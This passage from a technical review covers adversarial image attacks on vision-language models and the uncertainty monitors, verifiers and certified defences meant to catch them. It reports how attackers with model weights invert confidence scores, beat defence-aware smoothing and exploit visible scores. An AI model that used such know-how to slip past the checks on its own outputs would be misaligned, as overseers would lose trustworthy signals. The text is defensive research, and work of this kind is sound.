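| Retrained with the evidence objective as well | 54.2% | 30.6% |

Lu and colleagues report that the retrained model's uncertainty more consistently reflects how difficult an image is, so attacked images no longer look easier than clean ones. Retraining lowers accuracy on clean images by about ten percentage points, and the model still gets more than two thirds of the attacked images wrong. Protecting against perturbations of 2/255 lowers clean accuracy further. A version retrained with stronger attacks was 45.2% accurate on clean images and 20.7% accurate under AutoAttack at 2/255.

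These results may not carry over to VLMs that write answers. An attack on CLIP's label changes the same short list of probabilities that the entropy summarises. A VLM that writes answers chooses one token after another from a huge vocabulary, and much of its entropy concerns wording. An attack could make the name of an object nearly certain while leaving the rest of the sentence as uncertain as before, or more so. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes attacks that raise or lower such models' confidence without changing the answer.

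An altered image that misleads the model doesn't reliably raise the model's uncertainty. Whether it does depends on the attacker's goal and how far the attack goes.

### Detectors for image classifiers

Using uncertainty to detect attacks predates today's VLMs. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran each picture through an image classifier several times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They treated widely varying outputs as a sign that the classifier was uncertain. They combined this with a density estimate, which measures how close the network's internal representation of a picture is to those of ordinary pictures. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more in some tests, even when the harmless images included noisy ones.

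Feinman and colleagues needed the density estimate because classifiers can be very confident about some adversarial images. According to *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), they assumed that such images lie far from ordinary data, where a distance measure can find them. Later tests found that uncertainty-based detectors were unreliable against attackers who knew about them. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how an attack can evade the dropout measure.

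### Comparing altered copies of the image

Many newer detectors test how a model responds when the image changes slightly. An attacker tunes the pixels for one specific image, so cropping or blurring it may break the attack while leaving the content recognisable.

Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, built such a detector for VLMs that write captions. It works in four stages:

1. The software makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and compressing. The VLM's image encoder processes the copies, and if their representations stay close to the original's, the image passes.
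2. If they don't, the VLM captions the original and all ten copies.
3. A small text model measures how much the captions differ in meaning. If they agree well enough, the image passes after all.
4. Otherwise, a larger language model writes a new caption from the details that most of the eleven captions share.

The researchers set the first threshold using only clean images, so that about 5% of them would fail. They tested the system on LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL-4B with three kinds of attack. The system caught 91.2% to 99.9% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 4.0% to 7.0% of the clean ones.

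Comparing captions resembles measuring semantic entropy, but it cleared only about 1% of clean images beyond the roughly 95% that the encoder check passed. Most of the useful signal was in the model's representation of the image rather than in its uncertainty about the answer.

Comparing copies also fails when the model makes the same mistake on most of them. In one noisy picture of two motorcycles, the model reported three for most of the copies and in the final caption.

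Whether a monitor can detect an attack also depends on how the monitor alters the image. *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) detects attacks on CLIP by adding a border around the image and measuring how much CLIP's representation of it changes. The representation changed a lot for attacked images but little for clean ones. However, the paper also cites an earlier finding that attacked images are unusually stable under slight noise. A monitor that adds faint noise and checks whether the answers vary could therefore rate an attacked image as more trustworthy than a clean one.

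### Using a second model

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) checks a VLM's caption by generating a new picture from it and using separate image encoders to compare that picture with the original. If an attack has made the VLM describe a sandwich as a skateboarder, the new picture will show a skateboarder and won't match the original.

The method's detection accuracy ranged from 65% to 99% across the models and attacks tested. For LLaVA, it ranged from 73% to 85%, depending on the choice and number of encoders. *VLMShield* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 7.9% to 10.6% for the method in a separate test.

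Fares and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives a percentage point of each equal weight. If nearly all the images are clean, a one-point change in the false-alarm rate affects far more images than a one-point change in the detection rate.

Detectors trained on attacked images can do much better, at least on CLIP. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, trained three small networks to recognise attacks from CLIP's internal features and averaged their scores. A fourth, separately trained classifier must confirm each alarm. At an attack budget of 3/255, the system caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean images. Across five attacks, it caught at least 99.48%. In their tests, TTP, the border method, caught 95.56% of the PGD attacks with 89 false alarms, but only 59.08% of another kind of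 attack.

Wan and Yang's attacks targeted CLIP and did not account for the detector. Their system also needs thousands of attacked images for training, and avoiding that requirement is one of the attractions of an uncertainty monitor. Neither their system nor TTP measures how uncertain the model is about its answer.

### When nearly every image is harmless

Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, and one in 1,000 is hostile. Its monitor catches 90% of the hostile images and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others.

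| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless images | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%. In general, if r is the share of hostile images, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Even if the monitor caught all 100 hostile images, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. The share also depends heavily on how common attacks are. With the original monitor, the share is 67% if one image in ten is hostile and 0.2% if one in 10,000 is.

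The example's assumptions favor uncertainty monitors. If the scores of hostile and harmless images follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of hostile images with 5% false alarms requires an AUROC of 0.98. An AUROC of 0.90 would catch 57% at the same false-alarm rate, and 0.70 would catch 18%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's measurements fit this calculation. Their detector is a small network that uses CLIP's responses to 70 general descriptions and to altered copies of the image. In one test, it had an AUROC of 0.987 and caught 92.85% of hostile images with 5% false alarms. Confidence alone had an AUROC of about 0.90 with the same model, dataset and attack.

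The next table applies the formula to the published results, again assuming that one image in 1,000 is hostile.

| Detector | Model | Attacked images caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALD | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.1–99.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| VALD | MiniGPT-v2 | 99.7–99.9% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| VALD | Qwen3-VL-4B | 91.2–98.7% | 7.0% | 1.3–1.4% |
| Response profiles | CLIP-style | 92.9% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
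| TTP | CLIP | 59.1–99.8% | 0.089% | 40–53% |
| VoteAlign | CLIP | 99.5–100% | 0.027% | 79% |

Kadvil and colleagues report a precision of 1, meaning that every flagged image had been attacked. But their test sets appear to have contained only attacked images, so false alarms were impossible.

The low false-alarm rates of TTP and VoteAlign also depend on the images. Wan and Yang set each detector's threshold to allow false alarms on 0.5% of clean photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and then tested the detectors on satellite pictures. GeoLID, a rival detector, flagged 57% of the harmless satellite pictures. Resetting its threshold on satellite pictures reduced false alarms to 0.2%, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 84% to 29%. VoteAlign raised no false alarms on the 2,000 harmless satellite pictures, which is encouraging. However, a detector with a true false-alarm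 rate of 0.15% would have a 5% chance of the same result, and at that rate fewer than half of its alarms would be real.

Users also send blurred, dark and badly framed pictures. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared nine VLMs and found that such pictures often raise the same scores that a monitor would use. Borszukovszki and colleagues found that compression affected models less than noise or blur did. Two services with the same model and threshold could therefore have quite different false-alarm rates, and each operator would have to measure its own.

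The published detectors for VLMs that write answers don't separate adversarial images from ordinary ones well enough for an alarm to be good evidence of an attack, unless attacks are common.

### What to do with an alarm

In the example, a monitor that blocks every flagged image would reject 4,995 harmless ones to stop 90 attacks. This could make sense if attacks were frequent or if a refusal caused little inconvenience, for instance because the user could take another photograph. It would be hard to defend in a hospital, where it would block one legitimate scan in twenty.

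Referring flagged images to a person is a better use of the same monitor. The reviewer only has to notice that the answer doesn't fit the picture, not spot invisible changes to the pixels. Reviewing 5,085 images at two minutes each would take about 170 hours, or nearly two hours for each attack found.

On those figures, few operators would pay for the review just to catch attackers. But mistakes on harmless images are much more common than attacks. Suppose the model gives wrong answers for 20% of harmless images, and its uncertainty predicts these mistakes with an AUROC of 0.72, the average for the reasoning models that Raghu and Pandev tested. If the scores again follow bell curves, about 2,800 of the 4,995 harmless images flagged would have wrong answers. The reviewer would correct roughly 30 of these mistakes for every attack. Review would still miss about 86% of the mistakes on harmless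 images, and the reviewer could not tell from the alarm which kind of problem to look for.

An alarm can also trigger further checks, as it does in VALD. A false alarm then delays the answer instead of blocking it. On LLaVA, an image that passed the first check took 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 without any defence, and one that went through every stage took 22.9. If 5% of clean images fail the first check, the average is about 3 seconds. Captions for clean images didn't get worse. For one of the attacks, the defence raised the captions' similarity to human-written ones from 0.27 to 0.72, the same as for clean images.

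Requiring a second monitor to confirm each alarm helps much less if both monitors tend to make the same mistakes. If the second had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first and its errors were independent, the two together would flag 81 hostile images and 250 harmless ones, so 24% of alarms would be real. But a blurred photograph may well set off both monitors. If the second confirmed 30% of the first one's false alarms, only 5% of alarms would be real.

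In Wan and Yang's results, the confirming classifier removed 62% of the false alarms from the averaged scores and missed almost no additional attacks. This is a useful gain, but the two checks were far from independent. Each raised fewer than 100 false alarms on 100,000 images, so if their errors had been independent, they would almost never have flagged the same harmless picture. Both used the same features from the same model. An operator would probably gain more by combining uncertainty with information from outside the picture, such as whether one account has sent many nearly identical images.

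## Whether the signal holds when the attacker aims at it

The third premise of the argument for an uncertainty monitor was that an attacker can't easily remove the rise in uncertainty. This is false when the attacker has the model's weights. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues found that an attacker with full access can alter images so that the model gives the same answers but is more confident in the wrong ones than in the right ones.

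The researchers tested seven confidence scores on four open models and three sets of questions, with an attack budget of 8/255. AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations. The attacker in these tests knew which answers were right. An attack without that knowledge, tried on two of the scores, was weaker but still lowered AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46. The seven scores included token probability but not token entropy. Both are computed from the same distribution, so there is little reason to expect entropy to be safer.

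### Training a score to resist

Some of the seven scores came from probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to protect such probes by training them to give the same score before and after an attack. The table shows how giving this goal more weight affected the results for Gemma-3-12B on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture.

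| Weight on resisting the attack | AUROC on clean images | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.865 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.862 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.829 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.629 | 0.385 |

The most resistant probe had lost most of its ability to detect errors on clean images, and under attack it still ranked wrong answers above right ones more than half the time. A probe can't change the activations it receives, so it can resist an attack only by ignoring the parts of them that the attack changes, which contain much of the information about errors. Altering the image couldn't affect a control score that used no pixels, but that score predicted errors less well than the wording of the answer alone.

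Before running these tests, the researchers set a modest standard for success. A probe had to reach an AUROC above 0.55 under attack and do better on clean images than the answer's wording does. No probe met this standard for any of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. The closest, for LLaVA-OneVision-7B on POPE, reached an AUROC of 0.755 on clean images and 0.536 under attack.

Results varied more between models when answers ran to dozens of tokens. Under attack, ordinary probes kept AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA, but fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 on Gemma and Molmo. Neither model size nor answer length explains the difference. Token probability failed on all four models.

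Khanmohammadi and colleagues left the models unchanged. Retraining a whole network might work better, and some evidence from image classifiers supports this. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) attacked the confidence of an ImageNet classifier without changing any of its predicted labels. With a budget of 2/255, the attack raised the classifier's calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23%. For a classifier trained on attacked images, the worst attack raised the error only from 9.03% to 13.54%. However, this classifier's confidence was less accurate before the attack, and a gate depends more on discrimination than on calibration.

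### A second model as the judge

An operator can instead give the image, the question and the answer to a separately trained model, the verifier, and ask whether the answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 12 pairs of answering models and verifiers. The attacker always had full access to the answering model, but access to the verifier varied.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Verifier's average AUROC |
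|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None | 0.571 |
| Its accept-or-reject decisions | 0.601 |
| Its numerical scores | 0.480 |
| Its weights | 0.287 |

The difference between 0.571 and 0.601 is too small to mean much. The attacker had no access to the verifier, which remained slightly better than guessing. On the same images, one of the answering model's own internal scores had an AUROC of about 0.05, meaning it almost always ranked wrong answers above correct ones. A separate verifier therefore prevents the worst outcome, a gate that favors wrong answers.

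Using it to filter answers would lower the error rate only a little, though. Suppose again that 20% of answers are wrong, that the scores follow bell curves, and that the operator rejects the least trusted 20%. The error rate among accepted answers would fall to about 16.5% with an AUROC of 0.655, and to about 18.5% with an AUROC of 0.571.

These verifiers were small models, and two of the 12 were no better than chance even on clean images. Stronger verifiers may hold up better. When the attacker could only send queries, the judgements that survived were mostly those the verifier had been most certain about at the start, and a better verifier should make more of these. Access to the weights removed most of this protection. In the nine pairs where the researchers could compute the verifier's gradients exactly, its average AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.223.

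### Processing the image first

Compressing or blurring an image can disrupt attacks on a model's answers, and it may also disrupt attacks on confidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how far an attacker could move a probe's score without changing the answer, then checked how much of that range remained after simple image processing. JPEG compression at quality 50 worked best, removing between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the range, but it also changed between 3% and 36% of the model's answers. The attacker in this test didn't know about the compression, so one who planned for it would probably do better.

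*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, November 2026) describes a newer defence that restores answers more efficiently. The defence lightly smooths each image and then shifts, rotates or rescales it by a small random amount. The image encoder divides an image into squares, 14 pixels wide in LLaVA-1.5, and an attack tunes each pixel to its position within its square. Shifting the image disrupts that tuning. Moving an attacked image by three pixels often restored the right answer, but moving it by 14 helped much less, since every pixel then has the same position within a neighbouring square.

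The table gives accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, with attacks of 4/255.

| Model | Clean | Clean, with defence | Attacked | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.6% | 45.8% | 10.9% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.1% | 66.9% | 4.4% | 56.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 76.5% | 74.9% | 18.3% | 67.2% |

The defence requires no training and no extra calls to the model. Chen and colleagues measured only the quality of answers, so how well the defence protects confidence is unknown. The earlier results give some reason to doubt that it does so well, since blurring removed at most 47% of the range over which Khanmohammadi and colleagues could move the probe's score, and resizing and cropping removed at most 40%. The two studies used different attacks and processing, so this comparison is only suggestive.

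Any such defence must also withstand attackers who know about it. Chen and colleagues found that an attack designed against SmoothShift partly got around it, although accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model. Averaging a confidence score over noisy copies of the image fared much worse. For LLaVA-OneVision on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, the averaged score had an AUROC of 0.81 on clean images, 0.78 under an attack that ignored the averaging, and 0.20 under one that took it into account. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran the last test on only two of their four models, but it shows that testing a defence only against attacks that ignore it can be very misleading.

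### What a certificate covers

Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee against every possible change up to a certain size, including changes by an attacker who knows the defence. Randomised smoothing is the main one for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has a classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. A slightly altered image produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, give the size of change that can't alter the winning label:

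radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with colour values running from 0 to 1, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1,

radius = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

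This radius limits the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A budget of 8/255 instead limits each value separately. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives

length = (8/255) × √150,528 = 12.2

The attack's perturbation is therefore 38 times as long as the guarantee allows. A radius of 0.32 would cover changes of 8/255 to only 104 of the image's 150,528 values.

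Even if all 100,000 noisy copies that Kumar and colleagues used per image received the same label, the radius couldn't exceed about 0.95, far short of the 12.2 it would need to cover. Reaching 12.2 with the original vote shares would take noise with a standard deviation of 9.5, which would overwhelm an image whose colour values run from 0 to 1. An attack outside the radius may still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will. The mismatch comes from the method itself, since *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that smoothing with this kind of noise guarantees protection only against changes up to a certain length.

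### Certified confidence

A large radius doesn't mean that the classifier is confident. If 95% of the noisy copies receive the same label, the radius is large even if the classifier was unsure about each of them. Kumar and colleagues therefore average the confidence over the noisy copies and calculate how far a change of length r could move that average. If the average is c, their simplest bounds are

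lowest = Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ)

highest = Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) + r/σ)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. Suppose that σ is 0.25 and a model gives a right answer an average confidence of 0.90 and a wrong answer to another image 0.50. Ignoring the error from using a finite number of copies, the bounds are as follows.

| Length of change | Right answer could fall to | Wrong answer could rise to |
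|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 12.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At a length of 0.32, the ranking of the two answers could reverse. If an attacker can alter both images, the right answer is guaranteed to rank higher only up to 0.16. Kumar and colleagues tighten these bounds by using the full distribution of confidences instead of only the average. They derive both upper and lower bounds but test only the lower one, while a gate that has to keep out wrong answers depends mainly on the upper one.

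The certificate also doesn't check whether the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is 95% confident in a wrong answer, the method can certify that small changes to the image won't reduce that confidence by much. Kumar and colleagues state that they offer no guarantee of calibration. Emde and colleagues later estimated the worst calibration error that an attacker could cause across a whole test set. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs with ten labels, the error was about 10% for changes of length 0.05 and 47% for changes of length 1, even after training designed to reduce it.

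Smoothing has recently become practical for VLMs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the VLM answer a question about each noisy copy of an image, groups the answers by meaning, and certifies the largest group. The answering and grouping steps resemble those for semantic entropy, and another language model judges whether answers mean the same thing. The proof assumes that answers fall into two groups and that the judge is right more than half the time. With LLaVA 1.6, 100 copies gave about half the certified radius that 10,000 gave. On four large graphics processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds.

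The certified radii were similar to those of image classifiers, so they still fall short of an attack budget of 8/255. With the noise of 0.5 that Seferis and colleagues used, even complete agreement among 10,000 noisy copies would give a radius of only about 1.6. Their method certifies which group an answer belongs to, not the model's confidence in that answer.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

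Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible answers, and a larger set means more uncertainty. The operator chooses a coverage level, such as 90%, and the method guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least that often.

To build the sets, the operator first collects images with known labels. In the simplest version, each image's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If 90% of these scores are at or below 0.85, the method keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.15 for a new image. For the fruit with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, it would return "strawberry" and "raspberry" and drop "apple".

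Conformal prediction works only if new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, and adversarial images don't. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers on three image datasets. Prediction sets designed to contain the right label 90% of the time did so for only 27% to 38% of the attacked images.

They restored the guarantee by averaging each score over noisy copies and applying Φ⁻¹ to the result. A change of length δ can't raise this smoothed score by more than δ/σ, so adding δ/σ to the threshold compensates for the worst attack of that size. They usually set σ to twice δ, which raises the threshold by 0.5. If the figures in the fruit example are averages over noisy copies, the threshold rises from Φ⁻¹(0.85) = 1.04 to 1.54, which corresponds to a score of 0.94. The set now includes every label with a probability of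 at least 0.06, including "apple". It is more likely to contain the right answer but is less informative.

Gendler and colleagues guaranteed coverage for image changes up to a length of 0.125 or 0.25, and the operator has to know this limit in advance. For a change of length 12.2 with noise of 0.25, the threshold would rise by almost 49, so the prediction set would contain every label.

Their calculation also left out the error from using a limited number of noisy copies. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that a corrected version often returns trivial sets, and offers a different method that can handle limits on each colour value. That method relies on formally verifying the network, and Seferis and colleagues note that most such verification works only on models much smaller than those in practical use. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction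 Robust* (2025) reduces the computation needed for smoothing by using only one noisy copy per image. Prediction sets are also harder to build for a VLM that writes free text, because it has no fixed list of labels.

### Which attackers the signal still helps against

Uncertainty is most useful for detecting attackers who aren't trying to keep it low, such as those who maximise entropy. When attackers only want a wrong answer, a monitor will catch some of them by luck, but it will also raise many false alarms.

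Attackers without the model's weights also do less damage. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues altered images using a model's own weights, the AUROC of its token probability fell by between 0.44 and 0.76. The same images lowered it by at most 0.05 on other models. Adding a single fixed pattern to every image did no more harm than random noise, so the attacker has to compute a new alteration for each image.

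The evidence on transfer is limited because the researchers built these images using only two models, one at a time. Yuan and colleagues' attacks on the content of answers transferred much better when built using three image encoders instead of one, and attacks on confidence might improve in the same way.

Anyone who runs an unmodified open-weight model should assume that a determined attacker has the same weights. Keeping secret which uncertainty score is used offers little protection. Images altered to make token probability misleading also got past a gate that used internal activations. In the worst case, the gate accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. The operator needs something the attacker can't copy, such as a private verifier or random changes to each image, but tests so far suggest that these help only partly.

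Attackers can't run the most damaging attack on a closed model unless its weights leak, but showing users a precise confidence score can still help them. In the verifier tests, attackers who could see the scores pushed the average AUROC below 0.5 within 600 queries, while those who saw only decisions did not. It therefore makes sense to hide the scores and limit repeated submissions of nearly identical images. Existing restrictions on token probabilities also deny attackers useful feedback, though they frustrate honest customers.

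These precautions protect the uncertainty score, but an attacker can still change the model's answer. Yuan and colleagues misled closed models without access to their weights. They didn't measure confidence, so their results don't show whether monitoring it would have revealed the attacks.

No one has yet tested scores built from several samples, such as semantic entropy, against an attacker who targets them while keeping the answer fixed. The attacker would have to influence many possible answers at once, which may be harder than changing a score from a single run. The attack is easier if the answer can change, because the attacker can then make one false sentence so likely that nearly every sample repeats it.
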